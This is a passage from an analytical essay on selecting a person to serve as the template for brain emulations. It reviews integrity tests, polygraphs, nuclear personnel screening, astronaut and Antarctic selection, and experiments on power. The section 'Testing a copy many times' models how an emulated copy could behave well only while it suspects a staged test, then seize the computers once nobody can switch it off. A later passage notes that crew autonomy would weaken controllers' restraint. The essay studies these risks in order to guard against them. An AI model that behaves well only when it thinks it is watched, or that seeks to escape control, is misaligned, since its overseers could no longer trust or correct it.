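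Coaching alone may account for the Stanford result, without either of these explanations. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reviews archival evidence that the organisers coached the guards to create fear and powerlessness. Nobody coached the guards in the later BBC Prison Study, and they did not establish a coercive regime. Carnahan and McFarland never put their own volunteers in a prison, so nobody knows whether the more aggressive ones would have abused anyone.

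Less dramatic studies give some support to their finding about advertisements, which does not depend on what happened at Stanford. In *Recruitment Strategies Bias Sampling and Shape Replicability*, Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 1,009 students in all. They varied whether a notice mentioned things like cash, quick course credit or fun, and this changed the motives of the students who turned up and sometimes the results of the study.

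### Wording a call for volunteers

Hanna and Wang's model also helps show who would volunteer to be scanned, although they did not design it for that. Here *f*(*A*) would be the rest of the volunteer's life instead of a private salary. Unless they were dying or reckless, people would need a very large *g* to volunteer, either from the good they hoped to do or from what they hoped to take.

The organisers cannot do much about how public-spirited people are, but they can decide how much a dishonest volunteer would stand to gain. Suppose one notice offers command of a million copies of oneself, and another offers long, closely supervised work on AI safety, by copies that own nothing and that an outside body can switch off. An idealist might accept either, while somebody who wanted to rule would have little reason to answer the second. The limits would have to be in place, and believable, before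 anyone volunteered, because adding them afterwards would not change who had applied. The Danish pay results are also a reason to be careful about promising a fortune to the volunteer's family. If the organisers offered nothing except confinement and inspection, though, many decent and capable people would refuse as well.

No one knows how strongly such a notice would sort people. A Danish student who claimed a win in every round made 80 kroner, about $13. Barfort and colleagues tried different stakes in pilot studies and found no effect on cheating, but all the stakes were small. Someone who lies for 33 cents might still be horrified at the thought of betraying millions of people. The dice task would also count as honest a person who never bothers to cheat for pocket money but would do almost anything to control an emulated population. The studies also compare averages across hundreds of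 students, whereas a scanning project might choose one person from among the most determined applicants. A difference in averages is very weak evidence about people that far from the average.

The organisers also could not screen applicants by giving each of them a die. The task works because students think only a little money is at stake and have no reason to look honest. An applicant who guessed that the die was part of the selection would report every roll truthfully, giving up a few dollars to reach the next round.

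## Integrity tests, polygraphs and nuclear personnel screening

Unlike the students who rolled dice, job applicants usually know when someone is judging their honesty. Employers still test them with questionnaires called integrity tests, and governments also use polygraphs, background checks and medical files for their most sensitive posts. These methods have decades of results, mostly from people who could steal from a till or leak a document and could lose their jobs for it.

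### What the tests ask

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as how many workers steal from their employers, or whether a cashier who takes $5 should be sacked. Some also include questions about the applicant's own past thefts. Personality-based tests are designed to hide their purpose, with questions about traits such as dependability and sociability. Their publishers hope to predict a wider range of trouble, including absence, drug use and violence at work.

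Researchers judge both kinds by their predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later behaviour. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict behaviour at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In the most informative studies, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them, and later compares their scores with supervisors' ratings or disciplinary records. It is quicker to test existing staff and ask them on the same day what they have stolen, but this can make the test seem more accurate than it is, because people frank enough to confess in one questionnaire will probably confess in the other.

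Researchers then adjust the raw correlation upwards. Supervisors rate the same worker differently, which lowers the measured correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. They also correct for range restriction, because low scorers who were never hired have no job performance to measure. In one group of 23 studies, the raw correlation with job performance was 0.25. Dividing by √0.52 raises it to 0.35, and correcting for range restriction raises it to 0.41.

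### A dispute over the correlations

The 0.41 comes from *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a report for the US Defense Department that combined 665 correlations. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, appeared in 1993. For applicants whose misconduct someone else had recorded, the correlations were 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13. Ones and colleagues suspected that the tests measure general conscientiousness more than a specific inclination to steal.

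Almost twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. It used 104 studies and got much lower validity estimates.

| Adjusted correlation of test scores with | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | 0.34 | 0.15 |
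| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that workers admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct that others reported or recorded | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.15 |

Both teams found that the tests predict confessions much better than the misconduct employers discover. The tests may partly measure willingness to confess, or employers may miss most of the misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that studies by test publishers reported an average correlation of 0.27 with job performance, compared with 0.12 in other studies.

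In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. They added that publishers' studies might show stronger results for reasons other than bias. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), speaking for the publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, complained of coding errors and too little attention to misconduct, which the tests predict best. In their rejoinder, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reported that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some kinds of rejected studies had suspiciously high correlations, up to 0.80 in those involving polygraphs.

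Different standards probably don't explain the gap. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared only the studies that had followed up applicants without relying on confessions, and the gap remained. They thought the choice of studies, the statistical adjustments and chance were all unlikely to explain it. They could not trace the cause because neither team had published a full list of its correlations.

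In a later review, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that psychologists studying hiring had over-corrected for range restriction for decades. They had measured how much hiring narrows the spread of applicants' scores, then applied the same correction to studies of existing staff, whom employers had hired by some other method and whose scores had hardly narrowed. Without that mistake, the estimated validity of intelligence tests falls from 0.51 to 0.31. Integrity tests are an exception, because both teams that had estimated their validity had corrected the right studies. Sackett and colleagues raised the older estimate slightly, to 0.44, against 0.18 for the newer one. They had no good reason to prefer either estimate, so they averaged the two to get 0.31.

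Suppose half of all applicants would break serious rules, and an employer hires the half with the better scores. If the correlation between passing and behaving well is 0.15, 42.5% of those hired will break the rules, compared with 50% if the employer hired at random. If the correlation is 0.39, 30.5% will. The imaginary test in the hiring example at the start would have a correlation of 0.6 in this population, and no estimate based on applicants' later records is close to that.

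### Faking and base rates

Applicants have a strong incentive to lie on an integrity test. Ones and colleagues answer that the applicants in their studies had the same incentive, and their scores still predicted how they behaved. This is a fair defence of the tests for ordinary hiring, where an employer rejects the worst scorers and takes most of the rest, but a much weaker one for a project that wants the single best person out of thousands.

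Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates would abuse power, that half of those 100 know how to fake a perfect score on a test, and that 1% of the other 9,900 get a perfect score honestly. Of the 149 people with perfect scores, 50, or about a third, would abuse power. Choosing a candidate at random would carry a risk of only 1%. The test could still be useful for rejecting people if the 50 who can't fake it score badly. Such worries have led some writers to call for tests of malevolence that nobody can manipulate.

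Critics also object that few applicants are seriously dishonest, so most of the people a test rejects would have done no harm. Ones and colleagues reply that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject good people anyway, and will make fewer mistakes with any valid test than without one. A low base rate makes the test less useful but not less valid. Their argument applies well to choosing a template, because a scanning project would turn away nearly everyone, but poorly to an employer checking existing staff.

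### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy was in that position with the staff of its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the chart whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers what would happen if a department tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. An examiner still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails.

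| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Strict cut-off: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Lenient cut-off: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient cut-off: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the strict cut-off, the department catches eight of the ten spies but also accuses 1,598 loyal people, about 200 for every spy caught. With the lenient one, it accuses 39 loyal people, but eight spies keep their jobs and can cite a test they passed. The Council's committee called this an "unacceptable choice" and advised against relying on polygraphs to screen employees.

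A scanning project could tolerate the false accusations. The strict cut-off would reduce the share of spies among those who pass to 2 in 8,394, about a quarter of the share before screening, much as in the hiring example. If the polygraph were that accurate, it would be worth using.

Polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate in screening than in the 57 studies that the National Research Council's committee drew on. In all of those studies, people lied or told the truth about a specific event, typically a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer, and honest people may not know whether some small lapse counts. People can also learn to control the responses that the machine records, and the candidates who most want power would have the most reason to practise. Polygraphs do seem to frighten people into confessing, but the committee found no evidence that they do this better than an inactive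 machine that the subject believes is working. The committee worried more that officials would trust the result and relax other precautions.

### When punishment is no longer possible

The committee objected most to using the polygraph on job applicants. Examiners ask about past drug use to predict whether an applicant will later give away secrets. That prediction needs a tested theory of how such past behaviour leads to later disclosures, and the committee could not find anyone who had even stated one.

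Integrity tests have the same weakness. Of the 665 correlations that Ones and colleagues collected, 503 came from service industries, especially shops and supermarkets. Imagine two cashiers who could each take $200. Each thinks there is a 10% chance of getting caught and losing a job worth $20,000, so the theft has an expected cost of $2,000, and neither steals. One would feel about $50 worth of guilt, and the other wouldn't steal for less than $10,000 even if she were certain to get away with it. Their work records are identical, so a test that predicted those records perfectly could give both the same score.

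If the chance of punishment disappears, the first cashier takes the $200. The second still refuses, but nobody knows what she would do for a million dollars, or for control of a government. Nobody could punish an emulation that held real power, and it would have far more to gain than either cashier.

One result points weakly the other way. Ones and colleagues expected the tests to do worse in complex jobs, where dishonesty is easier to hide. Instead, the tests' average correlation with misconduct was 0.68 in complex jobs and 0.43 in simple ones. They suggested that people in complex jobs are supervised less and so have more chance to misbehave, which would make their true character easier to see. They called this explanation "purely speculative", and the finding rests on only 21 correlations from 2,246 people, all of whom still had employers.

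### People trusted with nuclear weapons

The armed forces have to fill jobs in which a single betrayal could be catastrophic. Anyone in the US military who works with nuclear weapons must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. According to Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, officials check the candidate's background, security clearance, medical condition and personnel file, then interview the candidate, mainly to explain the programme. The strictest category covers people who could launch a weapon together with others. After certification, supervisors and colleagues are supposed to keep watching, and a commander can remove someone for drinking, drug use, negligence, criminal convictions, erratic behaviour or a poor attitude.

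When Abrams wrote, the programme did not use standardised psychological tests, although he thought it should. The Department of Energy's own reliability programme now includes such a test every third year, according to its page *What Is the HRP?*. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the military's current rules require removal for severe substance use disorder, drug dealing or ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. They also require removal whenever the certifying official loses confidence in the person, which leaves a lot to one officer's judgement.

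In 1975 the services removed 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the programme, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978, fell to 2.6% in 1986 and was 2.9% in 1990. Abrams credits most of the fall to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Over the whole period, drugs accounted for 30% of removals and alcohol for 11%, while mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20%.

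All these people had already passed the initial screening. If 3% of them lost their certificates each year, and the risk never changed, about a quarter would be gone within ten years. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would live through those ten years in about five weeks, so a careful check before the scan would quickly go out of date. The comparison is rough, since an emulation's owner could keep it away from drink and drugs. The services removed 1,900 people in 1990, and Abrams concluded that at least that many unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. But some of those removed may only have smoked marijuana, and nobody knows how many unstable people went unnoticed.

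The worrying cases are the ones that screening misses. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four servicemen with links to the submarine base at Bangor, Washington State, killed themselves or other people. All had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong. One, a 23-year-old who helped to operate a submarine's missile controls, shot dead two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. Investigators later learned that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

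People certified as reliable can also break rules together. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. The Air Force suspended 92 officers, about half the base's launch crews, and later removed nine commanders. Most of the officers could have passed without cheating, but their commanders used perfect scores to decide on promotions. The reliability programme screens for drunkenness, drug use and instability, so it would not flag a sober, stable officer who cheated to get promoted. The military's rule that nobody may handle a nuclear weapon alone depends on each person objecting if the other does something wrong, but at Malmstrom dozens of officers took part in the cheating or didn't report it.

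By then the programme had also begun to discourage honesty about health. Officials focused on medical records and paid less attention to trouble at home or with money, which commanders considered far more dangerous. A broken finger or an eye appointment could get someone suspended from duty, and some of the most conscientious people avoided treatment they needed so they wouldn't let their colleagues down.

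### The case of Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and news organisations in the United States. Five people died and seventeen fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008, when the Justice Department was about to indict him, so no court tried the case.

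A federal judge then authorised a panel of nine, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. In March 2011 the panel reported that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, and the panel thought his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance before he started work. CBS News reported that he gave his psychiatrist's name on the official forms, but the background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. It also reported that the Army did not require regular reinvestigations until 2009. The FBI had suspected Ivins since 2004 but did not question anyone who had treated him until July 2008, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*.

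The panel's account depends on Ivins being guilty, which is disputed. *New Standard for Justice* (2011), on the blog emptywheel, pointed out that the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had been a consultant to the FBI's investigation and had suggested the study. It also objected that the panel had shown only that a dead man was psychologically capable of the crime. The physical evidence has gaps too. A separate National Research Council committee reviewed the biological, chemical and physical evidence but not the psychology. In a passage emptywheel quotes, its review rules out the flask of Fort Detrick anthrax at the centre of the case as the immediate source of the powder, and somebody would have had to grow more spores from it first.

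Not reading the file was a failure, whoever sent the letters. It is much less clear that psychiatric history would be a good way to identify attackers. The panel started with one man and looked back through his life for warnings, and did not count the people with similar histories who never hurt anyone. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. A scanning project that rejected everyone who had ever seen a psychiatrist would mostly exclude harmless people, and would encourage others to avoid treatment or hide it.

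### Testing a copy many times

Emulation would let testers start copies of a candidate from a saved state, put each one in a staged situation and watch what it did. They could offer one copy a bribe and let another discover an apparent way to take over its own computer. Employers have never been able to run such tests, and have had to guess from other people's records how a candidate would behave. Carl Shulman has proposed using tests like these to establish loyalty.

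Tests on copies of an emulated mind would give far better statistics than anything in this section. If the true rate of betrayal were 0.1%, and 3,000 copies each got a staged chance to seize control, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that none would take it. If none did, the testers could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. They would have to vary the details, because identical copies in identical circumstances might all do the same thing, and then 3,000 trials would provide no more evidence than one. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 betrayals if a million working copies each got a similar chance.

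A more serious difficulty is that a copy may suspect a test. It would not remember the earlier trials, but it would remember everything the template knew before the scan, including, presumably, that the project planned to run them. Suppose a copy cares only about its own advantage and thinks there is a probability *q* that the opportunity is staged. It will betray its owners only if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

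where *G* is what it would gain from a real betrayal and *L* is what it would lose if caught in a test. If the copy thinks a test is as likely as not, it will behave well unless the gain is bigger than the loss. The testers would then see perfect conduct from a thoroughly selfish person.

That suspicion would be useful while it lasted. Owners could maintain it by mixing staged temptations into ordinary work, so that a copy never knew which were real, and a selfish copy might then behave well for its whole career. But *q* would fall towards zero once a copy had seized the computers and found that nobody could switch it off. The testers could try to stage that moment too, but only on a computer they still controlled, and a careful copy would know that its takeover might be staged.

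## How astronauts and Antarctic crews are selected

Employers use integrity tests and polygraphs to find people who might steal or betray secrets. Space agencies and polar programmes worry more that someone will break down, or fall out with colleagues, in a place that nobody can leave for months. An early emulation would need similar steadiness. It would wake up without its old body, probably cut off from its family, and might spend years of subjective time working with a few colleagues, some of them copies of itself. Astronaut selection also resembles choosing a template in that NASA narrows thousands of applicants to a few finalists, whom it examines at great length.

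### From 8,000 applicants to ten

In September 2025, NASA introduced ten new astronaut candidates, chosen from more than 8,000 applicants (NASA, 2025). Applicants need a master's degree in a technical subject or an equivalent such as a medical degree. The Astronaut Selection Board then invites a small group of the best qualified to Johnson Space Center in Houston. KBR's *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process* (2025), a contractor's account of that spring's interviews, describes two groups of 12 arriving each week for five weeks, or about 120 people. So NASA rejected more than 98% of applicants on paper, before any psychologist had met them.

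In the first round, applicants have medical examinations, psychological tests, a preliminary interview with the board, and a day of psychological and psychiatric interviews. According to NASA, about half of the applicants return for a second round. In 2025, those in the second round worked alone on exercises in a mock-up of the space station and in teams at an outdoor site called the Rock Yard. Fitness specialists also pushed them to exhaustion, which let the astronauts on the board see how they behaved when tired. The psychologists then had to quickly summarize the results for the board and for the doctors who decide on medical fitness. Under the federal rules on eCFR, the board recommends candidates from the medically qualified finalists, and NASA's managers approve the selections.

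*NASA Astronaut Selection 2009* gives exact figures for an earlier class.

| | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,535 | more than 8,000 |
| First round | 123 | about 120 |
| Second round | 48 | about 60 |
| Chosen | 9 | 10 |

The number of applicants more than doubled, but NASA still interviewed about 120 people. So all the extra competition was in the review of written applications, where the board can judge someone's career but learn very little about their character.

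### Select-out and select-in

Psychological selection involves both select-out, which means rejecting people for disqualifying traits, mainly psychiatric disorders that spaceflight could make dangerous, and select-in, which means choosing among the rest for qualities that suit the work. According to NASA's current evidence review, *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), select-out relies on a clinician's judgement after a standard psychiatric interview, with personality tests as a secondary source. Select-in uses another standard interview, more tests and observations from the field exercises.

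NASA has screened applicants for mental illness since it chose its first astronauts in 1959, but it standardised the psychiatric assessment only in 1989, according to Patricia Santy's history of astronaut selection, cited by Dev and colleagues. Select-in became more important as missions grew longer. A Space Shuttle crew could put up with an irritating colleague for two weeks, but six months on the International Space Station made that much harder. In the late 1990s NASA's psychologists therefore analysed which skills the longer missions required and built them into the selection. They did another analysis in 2015 for voyages beyond Earth orbit and updated it in 2020 for the planned Moon missions. Anne Roemer, NASA's astronaut selection manager, says in Astronomy's *Do you have what it takes to be an astronaut?* that teamwork is "probably the number one competency".

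Both halves depend heavily on what applicants choose to reveal. Dev and colleagues point out that past trauma and a family history of mental illness are not always discovered, and that applicants have good reason to keep quiet about anything that would disqualify them. Applicants also try to look good on questionnaires. Sandal, Musson and colleagues (2004) found that this distorted four of the five scores on a common personality test, though the effects were small to moderate. In a second study, of 22 men applying for rescue work in the North Sea, those keenest to look good did worse on tests of mental ability. Their ratings of their own performance also differed more from those of two observers.

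### Why the results are so hard to measure

Between 1989 and 1995, 259 finalists for NASA's astronaut corps took a test of ambition and of how they treated other people, and 147 of them also took a short version of a common personality test. In *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection*, Musson, Sandal and Helmreich (2004) compared the 63 who became astronauts with the 196 who did not and found no difference on either test. Some finalists had the mixture of drive and warmth that these psychologists call the "right stuff", and others were driven but hostile or had little of either quality, but NASA's choices did not follow these differences.

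That study examined who got the job, not how the 63 then behaved, and there is even less evidence about that. Dev and colleagues know of no research that compares astronauts' personalities with an objective measure of their work, because so much of their performance depends on things they can't control. They do describe a 1994 study that used ratings. Agreeable astronauts got better ratings from both colleagues and supervisors, while those more open to new experience got worse ones. Conscientiousness, which predicts performance in most ordinary jobs about as well as any personality trait, did not predict the ratings. Perhaps all astronauts are so conscientious that the remaining differences hardly matter.

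Even if NASA tried to find out how well its selection tests predict performance, it could learn little because it hires so few people. Suppose that a test has a correlation of 0.3 with later performance among all the finalists. Researchers who could follow every finalist would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. But NASA can follow only the people it hires. If hiring has halved the spread of scores, this range restriction cuts the correlation to about 0.155, and the researchers need about 320 people. At ten recruits every four years, that would take about 130 years. AP's *NASA introduces its newest astronauts* reported that NASA had selected only 370 people in its history, and over that time the tests, the missions and the kind of people who applied all changed.

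Serious failures are even harder to study because there are so few. Dev and colleagues report that no NASA astronaut has had a behavioural emergency in flight. But even if all 370 astronauts had flown without one, the true risk could still be as high as 0.8% per person. Researchers also cannot separate the effect of good selection from that of training, private talks with psychologists and weekly calls with a flight surgeon. Rejected applicants never fly, so there is nobody to compare the astronauts with. National Academies reviewers also found that NASA's policy of restricting access to psychological test results had left most of the relevant information "more anecdotal than evidence-based".

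The nearest thing to a comparison group is the payload specialists, scientists and others who flew on the Space Shuttle to look after a particular experiment. They had to pass a medical examination but did not go through the astronauts' full selection or training. When Taylor Wang's experiment failed on the second day of a 1985 flight and mission control refused him time to repair it, he threatened not to come back to Earth. His crewmates took over some of his other tasks, and he got his repair time. Later that year Brewster Shaw, commanding a flight with a payload specialist he hardly knew, padlocked the hatch so nobody could open it in orbit, though he afterwards called the man "a great guy".

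Payload specialists have reported more psychological difficulties in flight than astronauts have, which could mean that astronaut selection works. Dev and colleagues suggest instead that payload specialists were freer to admit difficulties because they rarely flew twice, while career astronauts would have risked their next flight. Underreporting may also affect the medical records. Flight surgeons recorded 34 behavioural symptoms, mostly anxiety and annoyance, on Shuttle flights between 1981 and 1998, and nine on the first 40 space station expeditions. Adjusted for time in space, the rate fell from almost three per person per year to 0.62. Astronauts may have become steadier, the station's extra room and better support may have helped, or some astronauts may not have reported their difficulties.

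### Six men in a sealed chamber

From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in sealed rooms in Moscow, simulating a voyage to Mars. Russia had selected three of them, the European Space Agency two and China one, and they had trained together. They did maintenance work and experiments, ate from a limited store, spoke to mission control with realistic delays and staged a landing halfway through. All six stayed for the full 520 days, though they could leave at any time. Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked their sleep with wrist monitors and gave them weekly questionnaires and reaction tests (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014).

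On average the crew did well, with little sign of depression or stress, but individuals differed widely. One man reported symptoms of depression, mostly slight, in 93% of the weeks. Another developed insomnia that worsened over the months, and he made 64% of the crew's lapses on the reaction test. These two reported 85% of the conflicts. Two others drifted off the common schedule, one by taking long daytime naps and the other by living on a day of about 25 hours. For a fifth of the mission, at least one of them was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or awake while the rest slept. Only the remaining two had no trouble, and they were also the men the others talked to most.

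More than half the variation in the questionnaire answers came from stable differences between the men, and most of their reactions appeared early and persisted. Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter trial might therefore reveal who would struggle, which would help with selection. With only six men in the study, nobody can say how often a shorter trial would work.

The man with the symptoms of depression may also have been the most honest. Before the mission, the crew filled in a questionnaire that measures how far people exaggerate their virtues. He scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. Three of the others then ticked none of the depression items in 74 weekly questionnaires. They may have felt fine or been unwilling to say otherwise. A selector who picked the people with the best answers might therefore reject the most honest candidate, which would be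 a mistake when choosing a trustworthy template.

### Winters in Antarctica

Far more people have spent a winter in Antarctica than have flown in space. Palinkas's *On the Ice* draws on records of over 1,100 Americans who have wintered there since 1963. Winter crews live in small groups through months of darkness, usually with no way out until spring. Many national programmes screen people before they go, but the screening varies from station to station and is not always compulsory.

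In the early decades, the US Navy was already comparing psychiatrists' forecasts with how men later performed. The *Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic* found that the forecasts predicted performance, but advised caution because the data were limited. Over five years, the Navy's assessors came to think that competence at one's job mattered most and the make-up of the group second. They no longer considered neurotic habits disqualifying in themselves, except for extreme rigidity, though they took personality disorders seriously. *Mental Health Problems in Antarctica*, a later study, found that the link between screening and emotional adjustment depended on a man's occupation and on how researchers measured adjustment.

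Screening has not prevented every case of psychiatric disorder in Antarctic crews. In *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica*, Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues (2004) reported a 5.2% rate of psychiatric disorder over an eight-and-a-half-month winter among people who wintered at the American McMurdo and South Pole stations between 1994 and 1997. Mood disorders were the most common. Age, sex, education and having wintered before did not predict who would become ill. Palinkas told USC Dworak-Peck, his university's school of social work, that many of those who cope badly have no history of mental disorder, so a select-out interview would find nothing.

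There is also some evidence that screening helps. Dev and colleagues cite rates of mental disorder of 6.4% at McMurdo and 4.5% at three Australian stations, compared with 9.5% in the general public. They think stricter selection for the South Pole may explain why every case of depression in the 1994–1997 study was at McMurdo and none was at the Pole, which is much more isolated. But from 1994 to 2005, about 2% of the people wintering at the Pole needed drugs for depression. Unusually resilient people may also be the ones who apply, in which case the rates would be low even without screening.

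Violence is rarer and even harder to predict. In 2007 two men had to leave Antarctica after a drunken fight in which one broke the other's jaw. In March 2025 South Africa's *Sunday Times* reported that a team member at the country's Antarctic base, SANAE IV, had sent an email pleading for rescue and accusing a colleague of assault and death threats. The environment minister, Dion George, said that an argument over a task had led to an assault on the team leader. His department said that everyone on the team had passed background and reference checks, a medical examination and a psychological evaluation before leaving. The accused man apologised and agreed to another evaluation. The case shows that someone who passes the screening can still assault a colleague, but it cannot show that the screening was useless, because nobody knows how many violent people it had kept out.

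### Lisa Nowak and the yearly interview

The best-known failure of NASA's astronaut selection involved Lisa Nowak, a Navy captain whom NASA had selected in 1996 and who flew on the Space Shuttle in July 2006. In February 2007 she drove from Houston to Orlando, where she followed a fellow astronaut's girlfriend into an airport car park and attacked her with pepper spray. Police first charged Nowak with attempted murder. She later pleaded guilty to battery and burglary of a car, and served a year's probation.

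She had passed both halves of the selection and then more than ten years of training and assessment, including a successful flight. NASA commissioned an outside review of astronauts' health care. In its report, published in SpaceRef's *NASA Astronaut Health Care System Review Committee* (2007), the review committee noted that studies in 1997 and 2001 had already identified a need to consider human factors in selection, training and support. It recommended yearly psychological assessments, reasoning that people and their circumstances change and a test at selection soon loses its value. NASA began these assessments in October 2008. A flight surgeon who is also a psychiatrist talks to each astronaut for half an hour about work, sleep, colleagues and family.

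No one knows whether such an interview would have caught Nowak. Astronauts still hesitate to mention problems that could keep them off a flight, much like the nuclear personnel who avoided doctors. An emulation's owner could at least compare it with a copy saved before it started work, which a flight surgeon cannot do with an astronaut.

### Endurance and restraint

Endurance would be the easiest of the qualities NASA looks for to test in an emulation. A copy running at 100 times normal speed could live through the 520-day voyage in just over five days. Endurance is also harder to fake than honesty, because someone who sleeps normally and keeps passing reaction tests for seventeen months has coped, even if they were pretending to.

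The right temperament depends on the job. Achievement motivation is high among astronauts, but *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments* suggests that it matters less in Antarctica, and cites a study in which the more conscientious people there performed worse, possibly because they had too little to achieve. Dev and colleagues cite another study, of military personnel in isolated places, in which conscientious people did better. Extraverts suit teams but may suffer where there is little company, according to *Sensation seeking and adaptation in parabonauts*. In *Personality determinants of professional culture*, Musson compared astronauts with Antarctic staff and warned that findings from one profession may not apply to another. Unlike astronauts, who do one job, copies of a template might do thousands of different ones, so a person with the ideal temperament for some of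 those jobs would be the wrong choice for others.

Polar and space programmes also have experience choosing groups, which would help a project that planned to emulate several people. In an earlier Moscow experiment, in 1999 and 2000, three crews shared a facility without having met or trained together. One person left early, probably because of a quarrel at a New Year's party. The Mars crew, who had trained together, finished without any serious breach. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but having candidates live and work together before anyone was scanned would cost little. A project with only one template could not balance its crew, and if that template had been the insomniac, all six copies would have been making mistakes by the end.

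A crew that gets on well is not necessarily easy to supervise. The Mars crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight among themselves. Basner and colleagues recommend involving controllers in the training and giving crews more autonomy, sensible advice for a voyage to Mars. But if the crew were emulations and the controllers were meant to restrain them, more autonomy would remove that restraint. A close-knit crew with a grievance would be well placed to use the freedom.

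Astronauts have very little power over anyone. They depend on other people for supplies and a way home, and controllers on Earth plan their days. Wang's threat gave him about as much leverage as any astronaut has had, and he used it to ask for time to repair his experiment. NASA's selectors look for people who stay calm and fit in, and in the 1994 study agreeable astronauts got the best ratings from their bosses. But someone with these qualities can still obey a bad order, or give one when nobody is left to object. The selection board would not see this in the Houston exercises, because every applicant in the Rock Yard knows that the board is watching and can send them home.

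## Laboratory experiments on what power does to honesty

Astronauts have too little power to show how people behave with a lot of it. Psychologists and economists have instead given students small amounts of power, usually over another student's pay or work, and recorded how they used it. Many of these experiments test a remark Lord Acton made in a letter to another historian, Creighton, on 5 April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The passage, reproduced in Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, is about how historians should judge popes and kings. Acton thought they should presume that powerful people had done wrong, and presume it more strongly the more power those people had.

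### Does power change, reveal or attract?

Power may make honest people dishonest. It may reveal what they were already like, because people with power can act on wishes that others have to suppress. Or it may attract people who are already corrupt. According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), which takes this last view, people in power are about as likely to dislike it as a very tender-hearted person is to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

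All three explanations could be true at once, but they call for different precautions in choosing a template. If power attracts the corrupt, organisers should worry most about who volunteers, as the Indian civil service has reason to. If power reveals character, testers could offer copies larger and larger temptations before giving them any real authority. If power changes people, as it may change Russian officials, a copy that passed those tests could still become corrupt once it had real authority.

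Experimenters can rule out attraction to power by choosing leaders at random. Telling whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like is harder, because the same person has to face the same temptation before and after gaining power. If a student refuses to take $1 from a stranger, gets promoted, and then takes $1 from the same stranger on the same terms, power has probably changed her. If she takes money only once the prize has grown to $3, she may always have been willing to take $3. With emulations, researchers could start two copies from one saved state, give only one of them power, and later give both the same chance to take $1.

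### Kipnis's supervisors

David Kipnis ran the best-known early experiment in 1972. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that 28 business students each supervised a worker remotely in a simulated job. Half could raise or cut the worker's pay or order a transfer, and the other half could only persuade. Supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in just 32 of their 198 attempts to influence the workers.

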